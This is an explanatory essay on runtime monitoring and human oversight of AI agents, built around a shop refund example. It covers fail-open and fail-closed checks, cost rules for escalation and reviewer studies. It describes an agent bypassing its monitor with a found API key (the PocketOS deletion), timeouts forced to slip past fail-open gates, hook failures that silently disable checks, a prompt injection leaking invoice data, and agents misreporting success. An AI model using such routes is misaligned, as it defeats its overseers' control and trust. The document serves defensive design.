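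The shop can reduce the risk by stating in the reply that no money has moved, that the shop will decide by 11:00 and that the agent must not promise payment. Someone must also act on the outcome. Atomix reports to the agent whether the transaction committed, but the agent on order 17 finished at 10:05. Unless the shop starts a new run or notifies a clerk, a cancelled refund could leave the customer waiting for an answer.

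### When later steps need the real result

Some steps need a result that a "queued" reply doesn't provide. The ledger entry, for example, needs the payment company's reference number, which doesn't exist until the refund goes out, but the shop can leave that field blank for an hour. The delay is harder to handle when the agent's next decision depends on the result, such as offering store credit only if the customer's card has been closed.

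Ligatti and colleagues recognise this problem. They recommend precise enforcement for interactive programs that need an action to return a value before they continue, but precise enforcement generally works only for safety rules. So if the agent needs the payment company's real answer before its next step, it has to stop and wait while the shop holds the refund for rule A.

A system can sometimes guess the result instead. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up coding agents by predicting their next tool calls and what those calls will return. It runs the predicted calls in private copies of the files while an earlier call is still running. It uses predicted results only to plan further ahead. It commits changes only if the tool has run, the main agent has chosen the same call, and the files that the call read are still current. Otherwise, it discards the copy and runs the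 call normally.

On three sets of coding tasks, this gave average speedups of 1.27 to 1.35 times, and an audit of 4,010 commit checks found no result that TomasuLLM should have rejected. But TomasuLLM doesn't run irreversible calls ahead of time, because a private copy can't be used to try out a real payment, so guessing works for edits and software tests but not for the refund.

The payment company could split the refund into two calls, one that reserves the refund and returns a real reference number and another that confirms or cancels it. The agent could then write the number into the ledger at 10:00, and the shop could confirm the refund at 10:40. This is the "reserve first, confirm later" method in the email test, known as Try-Confirm-Cancel. A reservation would also reveal a closed card early, but the company would have to keep the reservation open for at least an hour.

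### Routes around the stage

A stage can hold only the calls that pass through it. If the shop's agent can run shell commands and finds a key to the payment company's API, it can send the refund directly, much as the agent at PocketOS deleted a database with a token from an unrelated file. Web requests that could leak customer data also have to go through the stage.

Salas tested what happens when some calls bypass the central service. When every call went through the service, it issued 18 commands and the outside system recorded 18 effects. When he gave some callers direct credentials, the outside system recorded eight more effects. The service's records still looked complete because nothing in them referred to the extra effects. Comparing those records with the outside system's log revealed all eight within 61 to 130 milliseconds, but each had already taken effect. The test assumed that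 the outside log was complete.

The shop should therefore keep the payment company's keys where the agent can't read them and let only the stage use them. It should also compare the stage's records with the payment company's list of refunds. If it finds a refund that never went through the queue, it can only try to recover the money with a compensating action.

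## Allowing or blocking an action when the verdict is inconclusive

A queue helps only while an action can wait. The shop may have to decide on the refund for order 17 without a final verdict if the customer is in a live chat, the rule has no deadline, or the monitor has crashed. It can send the refund and compensate later if necessary, or block it and risk denying the money to a customer who was entitled to it.

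### Unfinished runs and failed checks

A verdict can be inconclusive because the run is unfinished. Rule A's verdict is inconclusive at 10:00 because a supervisor may still approve the refund by 11:00.

A verdict can also be missing because the check itself failed. The monitor may have crashed, run out of time or lost its connection to the records it needs. Suppose a clerk has already refunded order 17, and the payment log is offline when the agent proposes a second refund. That refund would break rule B, but the monitor can't detect this.

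The two cases need different remedies. Waiting until 11:00 settles rule A, and repeating the check at 10:01 probably won't help. When a check has failed, a retry may settle the matter in seconds, but waiting helps only if somebody repairs the fault. If the screen shows "inconclusive" in both cases, an operator could wait an hour for a monitor that is no longer running.

Missing evidence can be ambiguous. If the monitor finds no approval for order 17, the supervisor may not have decided yet, or the approval system may be down. The monitor can distinguish these cases only if the approval system regularly confirms that it is working, and without that confirmation an outage at 11:00 looks like a final violation.

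A missing value can also produce a definite but wrong answer. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a bug in an earlier version of AgentAssert, their software for checking agents against rules. Two parts of the software stored the same information under different names. As a result, a rule about personal data worked during enforcement but evaluated to false when the software measured compliance. The same rule gave two compliance rates, and neither part reported an error.

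### Fail-open and fail-closed

A system fails open if it lets an action proceed when it has no conclusive verdict, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Bhardwaj and colleagues use these terms for errors in the checking software, such as a malformed rule or a crash. The terms also apply to unfinished runs, and a system can treat the two cases differently. Elkoussy and Perez's gate fails open on an unfinished run because it blocks only definite violations. The release test for staged actions fails closed because it holds the refund until nothing outside the shop's control can turn it into a violation.

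A gate can fail closed only if it runs before the action. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that some agent frameworks can only withhold an action's result after the action has run, so enabling enforcement can provide less protection than an operator expects.

### Recording an action that nobody checked

Whichever policy the shop chooses, its log needs a third label besides "compliant" and "violating". Bhardwaj and colleagues call it "unevaluated" and leave such actions out of the compliance rate. Suppose the shop issues 1,000 refunds. The monitor checks 900 and finds 18 violations, but the other 100 go out unchecked during an outage. The violation rate among checked refunds is 2.0%. Counting the unchecked refunds as compliant lowers it to 1.8%, and counting them as violations raises it to 11.8%.

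Leaving out inconclusive checks gives a fair estimate of the violation rate only if those checks are unrelated to the violations. In one experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues planned 2,000 missions with a particular model, but 1,365 produced unusable responses, nearly all of them empty. Among the 635 missions they could score, the model broke its contract about once. They warn that a model that returns nothing would plausibly have failed the contract too. Depending on how the missing missions would have turned out, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 68%.

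The shop should therefore report the number of unevaluated actions alongside the rate. It should also keep a list of them so that the monitor can check them once it is working again, ideally while compensation is still possible.

### Arguments for each policy

The classic argument for failing closed comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it, because users soon report a wrongful refusal but a wrongful permission may go unnoticed.

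Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to break the monitor. If the gate releases a refund when the check times out, a fraudster can get one by writing a complaint long enough to cause a timeout. Unchecked actions may therefore be much more likely to break a rule than the average action.

The main argument for failing open is that most blocked work is legitimate. If the shop makes 30 refunds an hour above $200, blocking them during a two-hour monitor outage holds up 60 refunds. If only one in 100 would break a rule, nearly all of those customers are entitled to their money. Blocking during an outage is also worse than a series of separate false alarms, because every agent that depends on the monitor stops at once.

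Blocking can also do harm if it interrupts a task. If the monitor crashes at 10:01, after the refund but before the ledger entry, a gate that fails closed stops the agent from recording the refund. It also stops compensating actions that have to pass through the same gate. A shop that discovers a bad refund during the outage can't reverse it unless a person has a separate way to do so.

### An illustrative cost rule

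A simple calculation shows when each policy is cheaper. For a proposed action, let

- p be the probability that it breaks the rule;
- H be the harm if it does and nobody makes up for it;
- r be the share of that harm left after compensation;
- K be the cost of compensating;
- B be the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate action.

Allowing the action costs p(K + rH) on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. The shop should allow the action if

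p(K + rH) < (1 − p)B, which is the same as p < B / (B + K + rH).

In the refund example, B = $15, K = $10, H = $240 and r = 0.3. The threshold is 15 / (15 + 10 + 72) = 0.155, so the shop should allow refunds like this one if fewer than about 15 in 100 break the rule. For an irreversible harm of $5,000, such as a leak of customer data, there is no compensation, so K = 0 and r = 1. The threshold falls to 0.003, or three in 1,000.

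With these example dollar amounts, the threshold for the refund is 0.155, but it would be 0.059 without compensation. The share r also has to include the chance that compensation fails. If charging the card recovers everything seven times in ten and nothing otherwise, r is 0.3. A shop that has never tested its compensations doesn't know r and will probably guess too low.

The probability p is even harder to estimate, and it can change during an outage. If one refund in 100 breaks the rule, allowing all 60 refunds in the two-hour outage costs $49 on average, and blocking them costs $891. If fraudsters learn of the outage and a quarter of the refunds are fraudulent, allowing them costs $1,230 and blocking them costs $675. A shop that fails open should therefore at least limit the number or total value of unchecked refunds.

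### When the shop can hold the action

A third option is to hold the action until the verdict is final. Each held action costs the shop W, including the customer's impatience and any extra support work, whether or not the action would have broken the rule. Holding is the cheapest option if W is below both p(K + rH) and (1 − p)B. With W = $3, the ranges are as follows.

| Action | Allow if p is below | Hold if p is between | Block if p is above |
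|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $240 | 3.7% | 3.7% and 80% | 80% |
| Irreversible harm of $5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% and 80% | 80% |

When waiting costs this little, holding is the best option for most values of p. For the refund, once W exceeds about $12.70, holding is not the best option at any p. The calculation also assumes that a final verdict will arrive. If it might never arrive, the shop has to choose between allowing and blocking when its own time limit runs out.

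### When an undo window is about to close

The same reasoning applies to an action that has already taken effect. Suppose the shop has no queue and paid the refund at 10:00. Until 10:30, the payment company lets the shop cancel the refund for $1, which leaves nothing to repair. After that, the shop can only charge the card again, at the higher costs above. The verdict on rule A isn't final until 11:00.

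Suppose that of 100 refunds like this one, supervisors approve 60 by 10:30 and another 30 by 11:00, and never approve the other ten. At 10:00, p is 10%, which is below 15.5%, so paying is cheaper than blocking. At 10:30, 40 refunds still have no approval, and ten of those will never get one. The monitor's verdict is still "inconclusive", but p has risen to 25%.

Let c be the cost of cancelling. The shop should cancel if

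c + (1 − p)B < p(K + rH).

Cancelling costs $1 + 0.75 × $15 = $12.25 on average, and leaving the refund in place costs 0.25 × $82 = $20.50. So the shop should cancel at 10:30, even though most of the remaining refunds would turn out to be legitimate. If the window were not closing, the shop would have no reason to act before 11:00. Reminding the supervisor at 10:20 might cost less than either.

### What products do when a check fails

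Agent products have no common default for whether to allow or block an action when a check fails to reach a verdict. Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines, is a useful precedent because its users have had to make the same choice about automated changes.

| Check | What happens if it fails | How an operator can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook before a tool call | The call usually goes ahead | Set `onFailure` to "block" |
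| Claude Code auto mode, reviewed by the server | Claude Code denies the action | Switch to manual approval |
| OpenAI Guardrails | The program continues | Turn on strict errors |
| Kubernetes admission webhook | Its failure policy decides | Choose "Fail" or "Ignore" |

A hook is a check that a user attaches to Claude Code, often a short script. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a script that runs before a tool call can block it by ending with exit code 2. If the script is missing, crashes or times out (after ten minutes by default), the call normally continues to the usual permission checks. The same happens if the script ends with code 1 and prints no valid decision, although code 1 conventionally signals failure on Unix systems. A mistyped file name can therefore disable a safety rule, leaving only an error notice.

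The `onFailure` setting, available from version 2.1.295, makes such failures block the call. It also covers failed web requests and unreadable output, but not hooks that run in the background. The default also depends on the set-up. A callback in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, blocks the call if it times out. On Windows, a failed script can also block the call if the computer lacks Git Bash. Installing Git for Windows can therefore turn a fail-closed hook into a fail-open one without any edit to the hook.

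In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews many of Claude Code's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies an action if the server that runs the review gives no verdict, and it can stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a run without a user, the action stays blocked and the agent continues.

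Claude Code is more lenient when it reviews a subagent's finished work. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before relying on it. Withholding the report would not undo the subagent's actions.

The classifier also treats some missing facts more strictly than others. It blocks a forced deletion if the command names its target through a variable whose value the classifier can't see, though the agent can clear the block by writing out the exact path. But if the classifier can't establish whether a code repository is public, it doesn't block a push for that reason alone. The stricter rule for deletions seems reasonable, since a wrong deletion may be permanent and the agent can easily supply the path.

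OpenAI's Guardrails library checks a model's inputs and outputs. As of November 2025, OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode", but it fails open, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If a check can't run, the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same result as when a check runs and finds nothing. In a log that keeps only this value, unevaluated actions appear compliant. The strict alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error, and the developer has to make sure that the error stops the action.

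### Lessons from Kubernetes

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes admission webhooks, outside services that receive requests to change the system. A validating webhook can reject a change. In the current version of the interface, Kubernetes waits ten seconds by default for an answer. If none arrives, it follows the webhook's failure policy, which either rejects the change ("Fail") or lets it through ("Ignore").

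Both settings have drawbacks. KEDA, a tool that adjusts the number of running programs, uses "Ignore" by default, according to its *Admission Webhooks* documentation, so an outage doesn't block changes but leaves them unchecked. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* recounts an outage with the opposite problem, crediting the company Jetstack. After a webhook failed, the system rejected every change that needed the webhook's approval, including the changes needed to restart it.

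Cisco advises operators to exempt the part of Kubernetes that runs the system's own components from checks, unless they have a very good reason to include it. The equivalent for the shop is a way to restart the monitor and run urgent compensations without relying on the monitor. Only a person with separate credentials should have this access, because an agent could use it to bypass every rule.

### Responses between allowing and blocking

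A gate can handle different doubts in different ways. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) propose six responses to a proposed action: allow it, allow it under observation, require specific evidence, escalate it to a reviewer, pause it, or deny it. They keep rollback and compensation separate from these responses, because undoing an action's effects is not a stricter form of denial.

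| Problem with the proposed action | If reversible or compensable | If irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allow | Allow |
| Doubt that the facts support the decision | Observe or escalate | Escalate |
| Missing evidence | Require it | Require it |
| Approver lacks authority | Escalate | Escalate |
| Unclear which rule applies | Pause | Pause |
| Prohibited for everyone | Deny | Deny |
| Earlier approval is out of date | Pause and decide again | Pause and decide again |

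If an action has several problems, the most restrictive response applies. Requiring evidence is more useful than a plain refusal because the agent learns what is missing. For order 17, it would learn that it needs a supervisor's approval and could request it. Escalating a prohibited action would be pointless, since no reviewer has the authority to allow it.

Reversibility changes the response in only one row, whereas it would matter more often under the cost rule. Under that rule, a small refund with a missing document might be worth paying at once, while an unrecoverable transfer should wait. The design also blocks actions when the controller is unavailable, because the software that carries them out needs the controller's permission first.

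Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 hand-written cases without a live agent. In one example, an agent approves an insurance payment of $4,800, and a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, which needs senior approval. They compared their controller, which checks again just before the payment, with one that checks only once. Of 23 actions that the final facts ruled out, 15 took effect under the single check and one under the repeated check. But the share of proposed actions sent to a person rose from 11.6% to 32.6%. The comparison favored the repeated check because the single check could not detect later changes. It mainly shows that the mechanism follows its specification and how much extra work it can create for reviewers.

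Responses can also be graded by the strength of the evidence. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. "Presumably" means that the verdict rests on a rough test, such as a search for suspicious words. It does not mean that the run is unfinished, because all of the paper's rules concern the past or the present. The operator can refuse only definite violations and escalate presumed ones, or refuse both.

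In nine scripted attacks on a medical-evacuation agent, refusing both kinds of violation stopped every attack. When presumed violations were escalated to a reviewer instead, the software failed to stop one attack (11%), although the reviewer might have caught it. Neither policy refused any of nine harmless runs. With so few attacks, the true attack success rate under the stricter policy could still be as high as about 30%.

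In the same study, an agent had to deliver a patient's record in 400 simulated evacuation tasks. Enforcement reduced rule violations from 77% of tasks to none, and deliveries from 100% to 85%. The rules allowed no destination for any of the lost deliveries, so the drop doesn't reflect wrongly blocked work. In a small test with a live language model, however, the software refused more calls on tasks without an attack (an average of 4.6 per task) than on tasks with one (2.4).

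### How much an alarm should change the decision

An alarm helps decide whether to allow or block an action only if it moves p across the threshold. The runtime-verification study by Kekatos and colleagues, which replayed stored attacks from AgentDojo and STAC, gives a rough idea of how far real alarms move p. Their general rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs in AgentDojo, and 71.8% of the attack chains in STAC.

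The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are, as well as on these figures. If one run in 100 is an attack, then 10,000 runs contain 100 attacks, of which the rules flag about 70. They also flag about 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless runs, so only 2.4% of the alarms are correct.

With the costs above, such an alarm would change neither decision. For the $240 refund, 2.4% of the runs with an alarm are attacks, which is below the 15.5% threshold, so the shop should pay even after an alarm. For the irreversible $5,000 harm, about 0.4% of the runs without an alarm are attacks, which is above the 0.3% threshold, so the shop should block even without an alarm. The alarm would affect the refund decision only if between about 7% and 30% of all runs were attacks.

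The results also vary by type of task. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because almost all of these tasks involve moving money. In travel tasks, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. A single setting for all agents would therefore block most banking work and miss most attacks in travel tasks.

More specific rules help somewhat. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced a rule that flagged every unapproved transfer with their rule about unfamiliar payees, false alarms on banking tasks fell from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, and detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0% of successful attacks. At those rates, if one run in 100 is an attack, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 1.8% to 2.9%. The harmless sample had only 25 runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by various models, the new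 rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are better suited to choosing runs for human review than to blocking actions. If there were one attack per 100 runs, a reviewer who received every alarm would see about 41 harmless runs for each attack.

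## When to ask a human

Escalating a doubtful action to a person helps only if that person is likely to notice what is wrong, and a reviewer who has just seen 40 false alarms may not. The shop therefore needs to know how often its reviewers catch a bad action, as well as what their time costs.

### Review before and after an effect

A reviewer who sees the refund on order 17 before it goes out can approve or refuse it. If they refuse, no money moves and the shop has nothing to repair. Reviewing it just after 11:00, once the refund has gone out, is harder because the reviewer has to choose a remedy, decide whom to tell and accept whatever the remedy leaves behind.

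Under rule A as the shop first wrote it, the supervisor has an hour to approve a refund that the agent has already paid. The supervisor could mistake the prompt "Approve refund of $240?" for a chance to stop the payment, but a refusal at 10:40 only starts the recovery 20 minutes early. The prompt should state that the agent has already paid the refund.

The reviewers may also need different authority. A supervisor who can approve refunds may not be allowed to charge a customer's card or write off a loss.

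### Pausing a run for approval

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. As OpenAI describes the process, a call to that tool then goes through four steps:

1. The SDK records an approval request, called an interruption, and does not run the tool.
2. It returns the interruption along with the saved state of the run.
3. The shop's software approves or rejects the call, normally after asking a person.
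4. The software resumes the same run from the saved state, without starting a new user turn.

The same steps apply if the call comes from a second agent that the first one brought in. If the review may take a while, the software can store the state and load it later.

On order 17, the run would stop at 10:00 and continue when the supervisor approves the refund at 10:40. With Atomix's queue, the agent instead carries on after a "queued" reply. Pausing the agent keeps it from promising the customer a refund that hasn't been issued, but also delays her address update.

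The saved state is a kind of checkpoint, and a software fault may resume it twice. As with a queued refund or a restored agent, the shop therefore needs to check rule B again just before the tool runs and build a reference number from the order number.

### When nobody answers

Every request for approval needs a time limit and a default. An example in Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* gives someone seven days to approve an expense. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. Anthropic states that Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, which is for unattended runs, denies without waiting every call that would otherwise prompt the user, except some that an installed extension can approve.

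If the refund is still in the queue, failing closed means deleting the request at 11:00. The agent should learn that nobody answered. Otherwise, it might tell the customer that the shop reviewed and refused her claim.

Once the refund has gone out, the software can no longer block it, and if no supervisor replies, the customer keeps the money. The shop has to choose a default remedy in advance and carry it out while it is still cheap. For example, if the payment company cancels refunds for $1 until 10:30, the software could ask a second supervisor at 10:20 and cancel the refund at 10:29 if neither supervisor has replied.

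### Anthropic's study of permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a discouraging estimate of how often people stop a dangerous action. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous.

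The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the remaining cells below.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

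The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both the classifier and the testers to approve every command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people.

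In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans. The higher rejection rate does suggest that people pay more attention when asked about the whole job than about a single command.

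Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The comparison was not randomized, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

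The main study has limits too. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a new default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may not have known what a normal command looked like in those projects. Anthropic also reports the 89% without a false-alarm rate, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the classifier on harder tasks and found that it let many harmful actions through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

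The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for these limits to explain fully. But 13.6% is a poor estimate for a supervisor who reviews five refunds a day and is accountable for them.

### Falling back to manual approval

Auto mode prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users can't change these limits. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on.

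This fallback gives the decision on actions the classifier considers dangerous to the reviewer who did much worse in Anthropic's test. However, Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems, which the user may well know. The fallback is therefore a sensible way to clear false alarms, but a tired user might also approve an action that is really dangerous.

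### Other measurements of reviewers

People have done better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, so they stopped about 60%. Participants in two other groups stopped 54% and 33% of those they saw.

In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers with an ordinary approval prompt stopped 45% of violations. Half of the requests were violations, so the volunteers probably stayed more suspicious than a supervisor who sees one violation in a hundred requests.

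Fatigue also appears outside Anthropic's data. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Some of the rise could be justified trust in the agents. Easier work is not an obvious explanation, because the size of the changes under review stayed flat.

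Escalating every alarm can wear out reviewers. At about 41 false alarms for each attack, a reviewer would have seen only about one attack by the 50th alarm. In Anthropic's study, people who had seen about 50 prompts stopped only about one dangerous command in 20. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as escalations accumulate, so the best threshold for escalating depends on how many alarms the guard has already escalated.

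### The cost of asking

The cost rule for allowing and blocking extends to reviews. In that rule, p is the probability of a violation, K + rH the loss if one gets through, and B the cost of a wrongful block. Now let

- c be the cost of one review;
- s be the reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of violations that the reviewer stops.

The shop pays for every review, and it also bears the cost of the violations that the reviewer misses. If reviewers never refuse a legitimate action, escalation costs on average

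c + p(1 − s)(K + rH).

Take the irreversible $5,000 harm again (K = 0 and r = 1), with p = 0.05, c = $5 and B = $15.

| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Allow the action | $250 |
| Ask a reviewer with s = 0.136 | $221 |
| Ask a reviewer with s = 0.9 | $30 |
| Block the action | $14 |

Asking a reviewer like Anthropic's testers is barely better than allowing the action. Asking even the good reviewer leads to twice the expected loss of blocking, because that reviewer lets through one violation in ten. A reviewer would have to stop more than 96% of violations for asking to be better than blocking in this case.

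Write L for K + rH. A review is cheaper than allowing the action if psL > c, and cheaper than blocking it if c + p(1 − s)L < (1 − p)B. The best case for asking is the value of p at which allowing and blocking cost the same, p = B / (B + L). If a review doesn't pay there, it doesn't pay anywhere. Putting that value into the first condition gives

s > c/B + c/L.

| Action | L | Lowest useful catch rate | Range of p where a reviewer with s = 0.9 is the best choice |
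|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $240 | $82 | 39% | 6.8% to 43% |
| Irreversible harm of $5,000 | $5,000 | 33% | 0.11% to 1.9% |

With these costs, no value of p would justify asking reviewers who stop 13.6% of violations. If the review cost c were only $1, a catch rate of 8% would be enough to make some refunds worth reviewing.

Real reviewers also refuse some legitimate actions. If they refuse a share f of these, the formula gains a term (1 − p)fB. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, f was between 8% and 14%, which would add between $1 and $2 in the $5,000 example.

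The cost c includes both the reviewer's time and the delay. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) separates a fixed cost for each review from a waiting cost that grows with the reviewers' queue. Each additional escalation can therefore raise the waiting cost of the others, while reviewer fatigue makes them less effective.

### Which cases merit a review

A review is worth most when neither allowing nor blocking is clearly cheaper. The refund on order 17 is an example at 10:30, just before the undo window closes. Leaving it in place then costs $20.50 on average, and cancelling it costs $12.25. Asking a supervisor with s = 0.9 costs about $7, including the $1 fee for the refunds that the supervisor refuses.

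The reviewer must also be able to get information that is unavailable to the monitor. A supervisor can supply the missing approval, and a clerk can phone the customer. But if the payment log is offline, a reviewer who relies on the same log can't check for an earlier refund either, and the shop would do better to repair the log.

When a harm is irreversible, asking a human is useful only within a narrow range of probabilities. At p = 5%, the shop should block a possible leak and have the agent look for a safer route, but it should pay a $240 refund without asking. A rule that sends everything above a fixed probability to a person would get both cases wrong.

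The shop can also group several actions into one approval request, so that it asks less often. A supervisor could approve the whole plan to refund $240, correct the ledger and email the customer. The software would then prompt the supervisor again only if the agent departed from the plan.

### Choosing a remedy afterwards

When a violation is already final, the reviewer is choosing between remedies, and some losses are too small to be worth recovering. Recovering a wrongful payment costs K + rH, and accepting the loss costs H. With K = $10 and r = 0.3, recovery is cheaper for amounts above about $14. Adding a $5 review raises that limit to about $21. Below the limit, the shop can just record the loss, but it should total each customer's small losses in case someone is exploiting the limit.

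The $240 on order 17 is well above it. The reviewer should first find out whether the customer deserved the refund. If she did, a supervisor can approve the refund late and the shop can let it stand, with the breach of rule A on record. If she didn't, the shop can charge her card or, if that fails, add the amount to her next order.

Somebody also has to tell the people affected. The customer needs an accurate account of what the shop will charge and why. A second customer, whom the shop turned away at 10:30 because the agent's refund had pushed the daily total over its limit, should hear that the shop will now consider their request.

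### What the reviewer must see

Many approval prompts show a command and little else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the software approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much reviewers benefit from better information. In one of their examples, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal. A reviewer can recognise the violation only by connecting the file to the raw rows and to the user's original restriction.

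They divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations stopped | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Call details, user's restriction and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

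The last version told the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It left the reviewer to judge whether sending it would break the restriction. The gain over the full log is uncertain: 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7. The total gain over the short description is much larger, and reviewers took only 17 seconds longer per decision, which is about 14 cents of their time at $30 an hour.

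Where possible, a reviewer should see an action's actual effects rather than predicted ones. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs a shell command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives an approver a short report of what changed. The approver in their tests was a language model, not a person. They paired dangerous tasks with harmless ones that used the same command. The report cut the share of harmless tasks that the approver blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, and the approver still blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. A report of predicted effects also reduced harm, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. The shop can't test a refund in an isolated copy, but it can read the payment company's record of what has already happened.

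For order 17, the reviewer's file could look like this:

| Item | At 10:20, with the refund still in the queue | At 11:15, with the refund already paid |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval by 11:00 | The same rule, now broken |
| Missing evidence | No approval yet; the approval system is working | No approval dated 11:00 or earlier; records are complete |
| Effects so far | New address saved | $240 paid, ledger changed, email sent, new address saved, ticket closed |
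| Options | Approve or refuse | Charge the card, reduce the next order, approve late or accept the loss |
| Deadline | The shop deletes the request at 11:00 | The $1 cancellation ended at 10:30; any later limit on a card charge |

The facts in the file should come from the monitor and the outside services rather than from the agent, which may report success after paying twice. If nobody knows whether a call took effect, the file should list its outcome as unknown. Hossain and colleagues' monitor likewise returns "unknown", a separate verdict from "violation", when its evidence is incomplete.

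If the reviewer takes ten minutes, the software should check that the call it is about to run is the one the reviewer approved. A good file can also mislead the reviewer if the monitor has missed something. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and a reviewer relying on its summary might have seen nothing wrong in the rest.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

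European law will require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers those that the Act classifies as high-risk, a group that probably doesn't include an agent handling shop refunds. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to make it possible for the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to

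- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The article requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

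These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

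Bringing an agent to a safe state can take more than pressing a stop button. Stopping the shop's agent between the refund and the ledger entry would leave the books wrong, just as a crashed monitor could. Halting safely would require finishing the ledger entry or reversing the refund, so the developer needs to write those steps in advance.
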